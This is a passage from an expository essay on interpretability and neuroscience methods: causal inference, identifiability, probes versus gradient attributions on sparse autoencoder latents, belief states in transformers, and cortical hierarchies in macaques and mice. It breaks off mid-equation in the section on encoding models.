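# Extracting hierarchical and functional structure from brains and artificial neural networks, and testing it causally

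## Representation, hierarchy, function and causal tests: the basic ideas

Neuroscientists record the activity of brains, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, record the activity of artificial neural networks. Both groups then look for structure in the recordings, such as an order of processing stages, a tree of concepts or a division into specialised parts. Such structure can predict a system's behaviour very accurately without producing it. To test whether it does produce the behaviour, a researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing something inside the system and observing the effect. "Representation", "hierarchy" and "function" each refer to several different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

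### Units, activations and recordings

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, and the result is the unit's activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the network as a chain in which a₀ is the input, layer k computes aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), and the last layer's activations are the output. An experimenter can read or overwrite any number in this chain.

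Brain recordings are less complete. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual kinds of recorded signal: the firing rate of a single neuron, the strength of one frequency band in the voltage at an electrode on the brain's surface (electrocorticography, or ECoG), and the brightness of one voxel, a small volume of the brain, in a functional MRI scan, which tracks blood oxygen. The ECoG and MRI signals pool very many neurons, so a "unit" in a brain dataset is often a patch of tissue.

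The activity of n units at one moment is a list of n numbers, or a point in an n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one per unit, and the activity's value along that direction is the weighted sum of the n numbers. Several directions together span a subspace. A combination of units can carry information that no single unit isolates. Suppose one unit responds to brightness plus the presence of a face, and another to brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first, which corresponds to the direction (1, −1), isolates the presence of a face. Researchers call a direction or subspace that stands for one property a feature. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" in a purely geometrical sense and leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace means anything.

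Two kinds of model link activity to the outside world. An encoding model predicts activity from properties of the stimulus, and in the linear version that Holdgraf and colleagues present it reads

activity(t) = Σᵢ featureᵢ(t) · weightᵢ + error(t).

The researcher chooses the weights that minimize the error, then tests the predictions on data not used in the fit. A decoding model instead predicts the stimulus from activity. Encoding and decoding models both capture only predictive structure, and the results depend on the stimuli, because the researcher cannot estimate a weight for a property that never varied during the experiment.

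### Three things called hierarchy

A processing hierarchy is an order of stages in which later stages compute on the results of earlier ones. The designer of a simple feedforward network fixes this order, but anatomists have to infer it in a brain. In *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, Burnston and Haueis trace the standard method to Felleman and Van Essen, who in 1991 looked at where connections between areas of the macaque's visual cortex begin and end within the cortical sheet. They classed connections that end in layer 4 of the sheet as ascending and connections that avoid it as descending. Sorting the areas by this rule gave ten levels.

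Most neuroscientists think those levels reflect more than anatomy. Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962 that a "complex" cell, which responds to an edge of a certain orientation anywhere in a region, gets its input from several "simple" cells that each respond to that orientation at one spot. Burnston and Haueis use the term "representational hierarchy" for the view that this pattern continues through the brain, with each level representing something more abstract than the level below.

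That view combines two claims, that processing stages have a definite order and that later stages represent more abstract features, and the evidence casts doubt on both. Hilgetag and colleagues showed in 1996 that many different orderings fit the same anatomical data. Hegdé and Van Essen tested cells in the visual areas V1, V2 and V4 with shapes of increasing complexity. Each area contained cells that preferred simple shapes and cells that preferred complex ones, and neither type predominated in any area.

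In the topological sense of hierarchy, the brain is treated as a graph, with areas as nodes and connections as edges, and an area ranks high if it is central. Centrality can be measured by degree, the number of connections a node has, or by betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. Neither measure depends on what information travels along the edges or how abstract it is.

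The same cortical area can rank differently under the two senses of hierarchy. V4 is at level 5 of Felleman and Van Essen's ten, an intermediate stage in processing colour and shape, but its degree and betweenness are among the highest in the brain. It also responds later than two areas placed above it. The rankings agree better for the association areas, which combine input from several senses, come late in the representational order and are usually hubs. Burnston and Haueis consider three interpretations: the topological measures might support the older hierarchy, they might conflict with it and replace it, or both might be legitimate descriptions of different things. They lean towards a version of the third, in which the brain is organised differently in different circumstances. However, they worry that this is too permissive, because some of the data that don't fit the older view come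 from the very experiments for which it was devised.

Another reason to interpret centrality with care is that a wiring diagram shows only the influence an area could have. A graph built from correlations in activity, which is what "functional connectivity" usually means, does not establish even potential influence, because activity in two areas can rise and fall together without either area acting on the other.

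A concept hierarchy is a graph that runs from general concepts to specific ones, in which each specific concept implies its parents. For example, a spaniel is a dog, and a dog is an animal. The relation holds between the contents of the concepts, so all three could be present in the activations of a single layer. In artificial networks, researchers look for these hierarchies among the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. A concept's place in the hierarchy is logically independent of the layer where it becomes readable. If "animal" becomes readable three layers before "spaniel", that reflects the order of processing, and being a spaniel would still imply being an animal if the order were reversed.

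### Three things called function

We can describe what a unit does in at least three ways. One is its selectivity, or what it responds to most. Another is what an observer can decode from it, alone or with its neighbours. A third is what it contributes to behaviour, meaning how behaviour would change if the unit were different.

Neurons can carry information about things they are not selective for, and the brain may not use that information. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle point out in *Representation with a capital ‘R’* that experimenters can decode houses and chairs from the pattern of activity across face-selective neurons, but this doesn't show that the brain uses those patterns to recognise a chair. They use lowercase "representation" for information that a system merely encodes and capitalised "Representation" for information that it reads out and uses. Only the capitalised kind explains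 how the system works, and they hold that testing for it requires a causal perturbation.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) adds a step between information being present and being used, in which the information is in a format that later stages could use. This step is useful because a network's input pixels contain all the information about whether the picture shows a dog, yet nobody would say that the dog has been recognised at that stage.

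Even without intervening, researchers can get some evidence about whether decodable information is used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision by Grootswagers and colleagues, who could decode the category of a seen object from activity patterns across much of the visual system, but found that only some of those patterns predicted how people categorised it. This narrows down which patterns the brain might use to categorise objects, but doesn't establish that it uses them, because a pattern and the behaviour it predicts may both depend on something else.

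Prince and colleagues predicted one person's average response in the fusiform face area, a region of visual cortex that responds strongly to faces, from the activations of one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They fitted the prediction once with ridge regression, which tends to produce many small weights of either sign, and once with lasso regression constrained to be positive, which tends to produce a few weights, none of them negative. The two models predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each model, the researchers then silenced the 1% of the layer's units with the largest weights and measured how far AlexNet's recognition fell for each of 1,000 object categories. The two patterns of damage correlated at only r = 0.149. Silencing the lasso model's units impaired recognition of several categories whose pictures tend to include faces, such as trombones.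 When the ridge model's units were silenced, the worst-affected categories included container ships and poles.

This result shows that two models can predict equally well but differ almost completely in which parts matter for what. It cannot establish which model is right about the brain, because it covers one region in one person and the lesions were in AlexNet.

Claims about modules use "function" in the contribution sense. A functional module is a part that supports one function and not others, which selectivity alone cannot show. The classic test is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first of two abilities and damage to another part impairs only the second.

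### Two identical units

The smallest system in which a unit can predict the output without being used to compute it has two units. A stimulus s is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It drives both units identically, so h1 = s and h2 = s. The output is computed from the first unit alone, as y = h1.

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the stimulus | equals s | equals s |
| Accuracy in predicting y | 100% | 100% |
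| Output when the unit is fixed at 0 | always 0 | unchanged |

Selectivity and decoding can't distinguish the two units. In the regression y = w1·h1 + w2·h2, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Ridge regression splits the weight equally, so half of it goes to a unit that has no effect on y. More data of the same kind won't help, because every recorded point lies on the line h1 = h2, and the units can only be told apart by how the system behaves off that line. Real units are rarely exact copies, and a little independent noise in h1 would let a regression favour it, provided no unrecorded unit drives both.

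Removing h2 leaves y unchanged, so h2 is idle. If the readout is instead y = max(h1, h2), the recordings stay exactly the same. Removing either unit alone still changes nothing, but removing both fixes the output at 0. Both units feed the output, and either one is enough without the other. A null result from removing one unit therefore shows only that the system can do without it while everything else is intact, not that the unit plays no part.

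*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes this problem in a language model, where one unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit, which means removing its contribution, changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount on the usual scale of prediction error. Removing the whole function/content direction from the first layer's output, and so from every unit that carries it, increased prediction error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Removing a random direction may have almost no effect, so the ratio is better evidence that the function/content direction is special than that its effect is large. Still, the paper seems right that ablating single units in a redundant network understates the importance of what they represent.

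Ablating directions has a limitation too, because it can hide which units affect the output. In the original system, where y = h1, the shared direction is (1, 1). Projecting it out sets both units to 0, so the output is also 0. The experimenter learns that the output depends on the shared feature, but not that h2 is unused.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three rungs, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets out in a table. For the two-unit system with y = h1 they come to this:

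- Association: given that h2 is active, how likely is the output to be 1? (Certain.)
- Intervention: if an experimenter switches h2 on, how likely is the output to be 1? (One half, the same as without the intervention.)
- Counterfactual: on a trial where h2 was active and the output was 1, would the output still have been 1 had h2 been silent? (Yes.)

Moving from the first rung to the second means setting a value instead of conditioning on it. Conditioning on h2 = 1 means selecting, from the cases that occurred naturally, those in which h2 was 1. The stimulus was on in all of them, which is why the output was 1. Setting h2 = 1 means making it 1 regardless of the stimulus. Pearl writes conditioning as P(y | h2 = 1) and setting as P(y | do(h2 = 1)). Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Ladder of Causation*, explain the difference with a shop that wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would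 affect sales. Sales records from earlier times of high prices may mislead, because the price may have been high during a shortage, when every other shop had raised its price too.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) define the difference between observing and intervening precisely in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. In a structural causal model, every variable has an equation that fixes its value from other variables and background factors. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. In their first example, X is the sum of two dice and Y is their difference. If we observe that X = 2, both dice must show 1, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If someone intervenes on X by misreporting the sum as 2, the dice are unaffected, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

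Setting a variable and conditioning on it can even lead to opposite conclusions. In another of their examples, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else, and doctors, going by a symptom, give it mostly to resistant patients. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did, so an analyst with only the records would recommend a drug that lowers average survival.

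Under the same model, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. This is a counterfactual, on the third rung, and no trial can measure it directly because nobody can go back and treat those patients. In general, observational data are not enough to answer questions about interventions, and interventional data are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, although knowledge of the mechanism can make both answerable.

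Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as the example. If activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses, refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because changing a part can be sufficient to shift the output even if that part isn't necessary for it, and other pathways may produce the same output. In the max version of the two-unit system, for example, switching on either unit is sufficient, and neither is necessary.

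On the counterfactual rung, networks differ from patients because an experimenter can rerun a network with fixed weights and no randomness on the same input, with one activation altered, and the new output is what would have happened. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless place most such experiments on the intervention rung, because they hold that a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed. That seems too strict for raw activations, since the network's own equations are such a model. Their caution has more force when the claim concerns a concept, as in "had the model not thought the request harmful, it would have complied". The experimenter can't tell from the rerun whether altering the activations removed that concept and left the others in place.

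## What theory says observation alone can settle

Recordings of the two-unit system do not show which unit the output depends on. This question is not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence and assumptions allow more than one answer.

### Estimands and equivalence classes

Joshi and colleagues define the terms for this problem. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if a researcher could compute it exactly, and an estimator is a procedure for approximating it from data. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class, because researchers then don't need to know which hypothesis is true.

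For the two-unit system, the equivalence class contains every readout whose weights w1 and w2 add up to 1. h2 predicts y equally accurately under all of them, so the recordings identify this estimand. They place no constraint on a second estimand, how much y would change if h2 alone went up by 1, because that change equals w2, which could be any number.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for causal models with yes/no variables. Each variable depends on certain others, and some combinations of their values may never occur naturally. Two models that differ only in what happens under those combinations fit any observational dataset equally well, so someone who sees only the data has to make the same predictions about interventions for both. If the models disagree about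 a fraction d of the permitted interventions, those predictions must be wrong for at least a fraction d/2 of them under one of the models. The bound doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits whose ink colour correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind, which is the usual check on a model. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time, as often as labels based purely on colour do.

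Interventions can settle such cases, but they require assumptions of their own. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure starts with a list of candidate models and repeatedly picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, discarding those the result contradicts. It stops when the remaining candidates agree about every intervention within a set limit, which took an average of 13.6 image edits per picture. Their shared predictions are guaranteed to be correct only if the true model was on the original list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some of the guarantees were invalid without any sign of it, and twenty extra random interventions exposed only 69% of the invalid ones.

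### Recovering hidden variables

Many methods infer hidden variables from activations without labels for those variables. The simplest is an autoencoder, which uses a function r to turn the data x into a code and a function q to turn the code back into x. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Joshi and colleagues point out that scrambling the code with any invertible function and unscrambling it before decoding leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One solution might have a coordinate for speech and another for music, while a second solution with the same error blends speech and music in every coordinate. Because reconstruction error cannot distinguish these solutions, the coordinates a researcher labels after training are arbitrary.

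It's natural to hope that requiring the hidden variables to be statistically independent would remove this freedom. It doesn't. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent and both follow the standard bell curve, and define

u = (z1 + z2)/√2 and v = (z1 − z2)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. Any process that generates data from z1 and z2 can be rewritten as one that generates the same data from u and v, even though u and v each mix z1 and z2. The same is true of independent variables with other continuous distributions, because we can stretch each one separately until it follows the bell curve, rotate them together, and then stretch them back.

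Joshi and colleagues cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the general result that unsupervised recovery of hidden variables is impossible without additional structure. A method can still find the right variables, but nothing in the data or the training objective would distinguish that success from a failure. Sparse autoencoders add the assumption that only a few latents are active at once (a latent is one entry of the learned dictionary, with its own direction and activation). This narrows the possibilities, but several sparse dictionaries can still reach similar scores, so a good score does not show that the latents are the true variables.

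Researchers in causal representation learning assume that hidden variables c produced the data through an unknown function, x = g(c), and look for further assumptions strong enough to determine c up to reordering and rescaling. These usually involve data gathered under several different interventions on the hidden variables. The bell-curve example shows why such data helps. Suppose we have pairs of samples between which only z1 changed. Within each pair, one number differs in the original coordinates, but both differ in the rotated coordinates. If we assume that each change affects as few variables as possible, we can reject the rotated version.

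Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, a method for language models that learns from pairs of this kind. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary between the paired texts, without labels for which concept changed in which pair. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. The concepts it can recover depend on how the texts vary, which researchers often can't control in natural text.

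Full recovery isn't always necessary. Joshi and colleagues say that a linear classifier works equally well after any linear remixing of the coordinates. Steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates.

### What recordings leave open about an edit

Researchers usually rank sparse autoencoder latents by how closely their activations track some behaviour, then steer with the top ones or ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask whether this observational evidence determines the results of the interventions.

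They write H for the activations on a prompt, F(H) for the model's output (the log-probability of the expected answer) and Δ(H) for the edit that the intervention adds to H. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt. Ablation subtracts whatever the latent contributed, so its edit varies from prompt to prompt. Their estimand, the intervention attribution, is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)],

where E is the average over prompts and the gradient ∇F gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. The attribution is therefore the average effect the edit would have if the output responded to it in a straight line.

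Two dimensions are enough to show that recordings may not identify this quantity. Suppose the data always have x1 = x2, and compare

F = x1 and G = x1 + 5(x1 − x2).

The bracket is zero on every observation, so F and G agree on all the data. If we raise x2 by 1 and hold x1 fixed, F stays the same and G falls by 5. Any other number in place of the 5 would fit the data equally well, so the effect could have been any size, positive or negative. This is the two-unit system again, with readout weights of (1, 0) for F and (6, −5) for G.

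If we instead raise x1 and x2 together by 1, both functions rise by 1. That edit moves along the line where the data lie, so the recordings do contain information about it.

The general result has the same form. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, which is the line x1 = x2 in the example. Take any vector ζ orthogonal to V and any observed point x₀, and add ζ·(x − x₀) to F. The new function matches F at every observed point, so every correlation, rank test or probe coefficient stays the same, but the attribution shifts by ū·ζ, where ū is the average edit. Unless ū lies in V, some choice of ζ gives the attribution any real value, so the observations determine neither its size nor its sign. Requiring the function to be smooth doesn't help, because the added term is linear.

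How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the activation space the data cover. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length. Each group in their evaluation data had at most eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions in a space with many thousands. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V. They note that V could be small even if the span over all possible prompts is large. I take the theorem as a strong reason to doubt what observation can settle with samples of ordinary size, and a weaker reason to doubt what unlimited observation of varied prompts could settle.

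For an artificial network, researchers can easily get the missing information by computing the gradient for a prompt with one backward pass, the calculation used in training. Neuroscientists have no equivalent calculation for a brain. The gradient is more than an observation because it is the effect of a very small intervention, worked out from the network's equations.

### Why a probe and an attribution disagree

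A correlation doesn't predict how large an effect an edit will have. To get such a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, a regression of the output on the latent's score, and multiply its slope by the average edit. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and prove that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

They give a small example of each term. The last column of the table gives the average effect of the whole edit, calculated directly from F.

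| Activations | Output F | Edit | Probe-implied change ρ | Attribution α | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x1 = x2 always | x2 | add 1 to x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | x²/4 | set to 0 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |

With x³, the gap is a Stein residual. The regression line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points. This residual appears when the output is curved across prompts, but vanishes if F is linear or the activations follow a non-degenerate multivariate normal distribution.

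When x1 = x2, the gap is the omitted-variable bias familiar from social science. The probe attributes x2's effect to x1 because the two always move together. In a language model, the omitted variables are often at other positions in the text. For example, a probe fitted to the last word implies that ablating a latent active only on earlier words has no effect.

The edit–gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together. In the ablation example, the prompt with the large edit is also the one where the curve is steep, so multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity misses this term. The covariance is zero for steering, which uses a fixed edit, but it can be large when ablating a latent that is rarely active.

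The last column also shows that the attribution can differ from the actual effect. In the ablation example, the probe's estimate is exactly right, while the attribution is twice the actual effect. Observation does well when an intervention leads to states that also occur naturally. Here, setting 2 to 0 moves the system from one observed state to another, so the data already include the output at both. The attribution is wrong because the gradient describes the system only near the starting point.

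### The gap in real models

Guo and colleagues tested four public pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder. The language models were GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and simple addition, they used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. Their main selection method was FDFI, which measures feature importance using only recorded activations and outputs.

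For the selected latents, the typical attribution was only 3–5% of the probe's slope. In small steering experiments, the attribution matched the measured response almost exactly in all four models. For latents chosen for their large slopes, the slope was more than a hundred times the measured response.

Ablating single latents gave a check that didn't rely on small steps. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The scoring counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last position, which lowers its score. Correlations with the actual effects are a fairer comparison, and they averaged 0.57–0.97 across models for the gradient and between −0.05 and 0.42 for the probe. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided predicting zero, but their predictions still differed in sign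 from the attribution in 16–54% of cases and typically overstated the size of the effect at least threefold.

The paper's example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first, out of 39, changed this probability to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both results closely. The example was chosen after the overall results were known, by a rule that required the attribution to do better than FDFI. No other case qualified, so the example illustrates the gap but is not evidence of how common it is.

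The attribution is less accurate at choosing latents when the interventions are large. Its ability to identify the candidate latent with the strongest steering response could be tested in 28 combinations of model and task. It ranked that latent first in all 28 when the steps were one standard deviation, in 16 when they were as large as the latent's highest observed activation, and in 5 when they were five times that size. About 3 would be expected by chance, and FDFI's statistic succeeded in 2 to 4 at every step size. In another test, on held-out prompts, ablating sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation in every combination, but the advantage over FDFI's sets was not statistically reliable.

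So the attribution is a good guide to the effects of small edits, but it is unreliable for the heavy steering that people often use in practice. Even an accurate attribution wouldn't show that a latent is necessary for a behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it.

### Causal states are predictive

Computational mechanics is a theory of what an observer has to remember to predict a sequence as well as possible. Its central concept is the misleadingly named "causal state". Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

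The golden mean process, a standard example, produces a string of 0s and 1s in which a 1 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability and a 0 is always followed by 1. The probabilities of future symbols depend only on whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. The process therefore has two causal states, and an observer who remembers only the last symbol can predict as well as one who remembers the whole past.

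These states are defined entirely by conditional probabilities, which are on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. Two machines could print this sequence in different ways. One reads the last symbol on the paper to determine what to print next, while the other uses an internal switch and never reads the paper. Their output is statistically identical, so they have the same causal states. But if we wait for a 0 and overwrite it with a 1, the first machine next prints 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the second is certain to print 1. The causal states therefore contain what an observer needs to know, but they don't determine how the machine works.

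Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, found the same ambiguity in simulated nervous systems. Networks that generated their own rhythm and drove their surroundings with it had similar amounts of information about what the surroundings would do next to passive networks driven by their surroundings. Networks evolved to perform a categorization task also had about as much predictive information as random networks that couldn't perform it.

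The researchers could tell the self-driven and passive networks apart by tracking, moment by moment, whether the information came from the network's past or from its surroundings' past. This worked only at the start of each trial. The surroundings began each trial in a different state, so they and the network varied independently for a short time before they synchronized, like data points off the line x1 = x2. Observation can sometimes answer a causal question if the system produces such variation on its own, but here the researchers had set the starting states themselves.

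### Belief states in transformers

If prediction requires a particular kind of memory, a network trained to predict might develop it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has an unseen state that changes at random and emits symbols as it does so.

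An ideal observer who knows the rules but can't see the state keeps a belief, which is a list η of probabilities for the possible states. After a symbol x, the belief becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x and moving from each state to each other state, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the golden mean process this is very simple. Before seeing anything, the observer gives probability 2/3 to the state that follows a 1 and 1/3 to the state that follows a 0, and a single symbol removes all doubt. In a three-state process called Mess3 the doubt persists, and the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle.

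Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's beliefs from the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared on held-out inputs. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, it disappeared.

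The Mess3 picture is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Mess3 the belief can be calculated from the probabilities of the next symbol, which the network is trained to output anyway. A second process, RRXOR, is more informative because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This suggests that the network keeps information about symbols beyond the next one, but a regression doesn't establish that the network uses that information.

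Later work tested beliefs by intervening on them. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simple automata, or "agents", that respond to each other. A linear readout could recover beliefs about each agent from that agent's own subspace. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved the prediction about 98% of the way from the one expected if the edit had no effect to the correct one for the substituted belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. The method did not steer every process tried.

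Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process of two sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. So fitting a two-agent description to data doesn't show that two agents produced the data, although the description may still be a compact way to store what a predictor needs.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open language models not trained on such processes. They prompted each with 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83–0.99. Overwriting the belief in the later layers moved the models' predictions to those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. Edits to early layers often failed, apparently because later layers restored the original information.

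These interventions are much better evidence than the regressions that preceded them, but they leave the RRXOR question open. The next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so replacing the belief also replaces those probabilities, which alone might explain the change in the output. Balcells and colleagues therefore also steered in directions that alter the belief without altering the next-symbol probabilities. They could decode the change from later layers but could not establish whether it affects the model's predictions beyond the next symbol. *Markovian Circuit Tracing (2026)* requires that any discrete states proposed inside a transformer predict transitions in held-out data, and that intervening on a particular state have the effect expected of that state.

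## Structure read from brain recordings

Researchers can check a regression fitted to a transformer's activations by overwriting those activations and running the model again. Neuroscientists can seldom do the same with a brain, so most claims about how a brain is organised are based on its wiring, the timing of its responses, or statistical comparisons with artificial networks.

### Ordering areas by their connections

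Felleman and Van Essen built their 1991 hierarchy of the macaque's visual cortex from published tracing experiments. In these experiments, an anatomist injects a substance that travels along nerve fibres, then checks which of the cortex's six layers contain the cells where a connection starts and which contain its endings. Their layer-4 rule was part of a fuller scheme for inferring the direction of a connection:

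| Direction | Where the connection ends | Where its cells of origin lie |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | mainly layer 4 | mostly above layer 4, or on both sides |
| Lateral | all layers about equally | on both sides of layer 4 |
| Descending | layers other than 4 | mostly below layer 4, or on both sides |

"Mostly" meant more than 70% of the cells. An origin on both sides of layer 4 fits all three directions, so in those cases only the endings could indicate the direction.

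Felleman and Van Essen then combined the pairwise directions into one order. An area had to be above every area that sent it ascending connections and below every area that sent it descending ones. V1 wasn't above any other cortical area, so it went at the bottom. V2 was above only V1, so it went next. The motion area MT had to be above four areas and below seven others, and they placed it on the fifth level. Where the rules left a choice, they put the area as low as they could.

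The finished hierarchy had 32 areas and conflicted with only three of the pairwise relationships. But interpreting the data required many judgement calls, and 33 of the links were irregular, for example because the endings were intermediate between two patterns. Felleman and Van Essen left open whether the cortex is only roughly hierarchical, or strictly hierarchical but measured with noisy methods.

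A more serious problem is that Hilgetag and colleagues' computer search found at least 150,000 rival orderings that each broke six of the anatomical constraints, whereas the published ordering broke eight by the same count. V1 and V2 kept their low positions, so the anatomical data determine the bottom of the hierarchy but not the exact ranks of the areas above it.

Anatomists have since found a graded measure, the percentage of a connection's source cells that lie in the upper layers. This percentage closely tracks the number of levels between the two connected areas. The one exception is the frontal eye field's connection to V4, which looks like an ascending one even though the frontal eye field is well above V4 in the 1991 hierarchy.

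Signals can also skip levels. Connections cross 1.8 levels on average. V1 connects directly to V3, and V3 connects directly to areas on the tenth level, so a signal could cross the whole hierarchy with a single relay.

### Ordering areas by timing

In *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy*, Siegle, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested whether activity follows the order suggested by the wiring. They recorded from six areas of visual cortex and two areas of the thalamus, including the relay between the eye and V1, often from most of these areas at once. An algorithm had already given each area an anatomical score by searching for the most self-consistent order in data from tracing experiments in 1,256 mice.

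When the whole screen flashed, areas with higher scores took longer on average to fire their first spike (correlation r = 0.95). Neurons in higher areas also responded to larger patches of the visual field (r = 0.97), and their activity took longer to die away after a flash (r = 0.86). The timescale of spontaneous activity, measured while the animals looked at a grey screen, did not correlate with an area's score (r = −0.24), although earlier work in primates and mice had found slower fluctuations in higher areas.

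These correlations are very high but based on eight points, one per area. Neurons within an area varied widely in latency, and 4 of the 28 pairs of areas did not differ reliably, including V1 and the thalamic relay that feeds it.

Siegle and colleagues also measured spike timing in pairs of neurons. They counted a pair as functionally connected if the two tended to spike within 10 milliseconds of each other, after correcting for slower fluctuations that both shared. About 16,000 of 2.1 million pairs within the cortex qualified. Which of two areas tended to spike first correlated with the difference in their anatomical scores (r = 0.74). This held while the mice watched moving gratings but not during spontaneous activity, so the timing order seems to depend on visual stimulation.

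Earlier responses in one area also don't establish that it influences another. If the thalamus sent signals to one area by a faster route than to the other, the first would always respond earlier, even if nothing passed between them. Siegle and colleagues simulated networks ranging from completely parallel to purely hierarchical, and their recordings most resembled a hierarchy with abundant feedback. This is evidence against a purely parallel arrangement, but they compared the recordings only with simple simulated architectures. They recorded from 6 of the mouse's 16 visual cortical areas and call a single hierarchy score a crude, first-order description.

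Twelve mice also learned to lick a spout when a repeating picture changed. The researchers trained decoders on 20 neurons at a time to detect the changes. The decoders detected them in every area, but their trial-by-trial outputs matched the mouse's behaviour better in higher areas, and the strength of the match correlated with the anatomical score (r = 0.88). There was no match in the thalamic relay. Higher areas may therefore contribute more directly to the decision, but a signal that reaches them after the decision could produce the same correlation.

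Neural activity can reveal which brain region a neuron belongs to. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on data from 73 mice to predict neural activity from behaviour and behaviour from neural activity, then adapted it to ten new mice. A linear classifier could predict which of five regions a neuron was in from the numbers the model had learned for that neuron, although the model had never been given region labels. This suggests that regions differ in how their activity relates to behaviour, but it isn't evidence that one region computes on the results of another.

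### Encoding models and representational similarity

Researchers often compare each brain area with a layer of an artificial network to find out what the area represents. Both main methods start by showing the same images to the brain and the network.

For this comparison, the features in an encoding model are the layer's activations. Let A be a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let y be the responses of one neuron or voxel to those images. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

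‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

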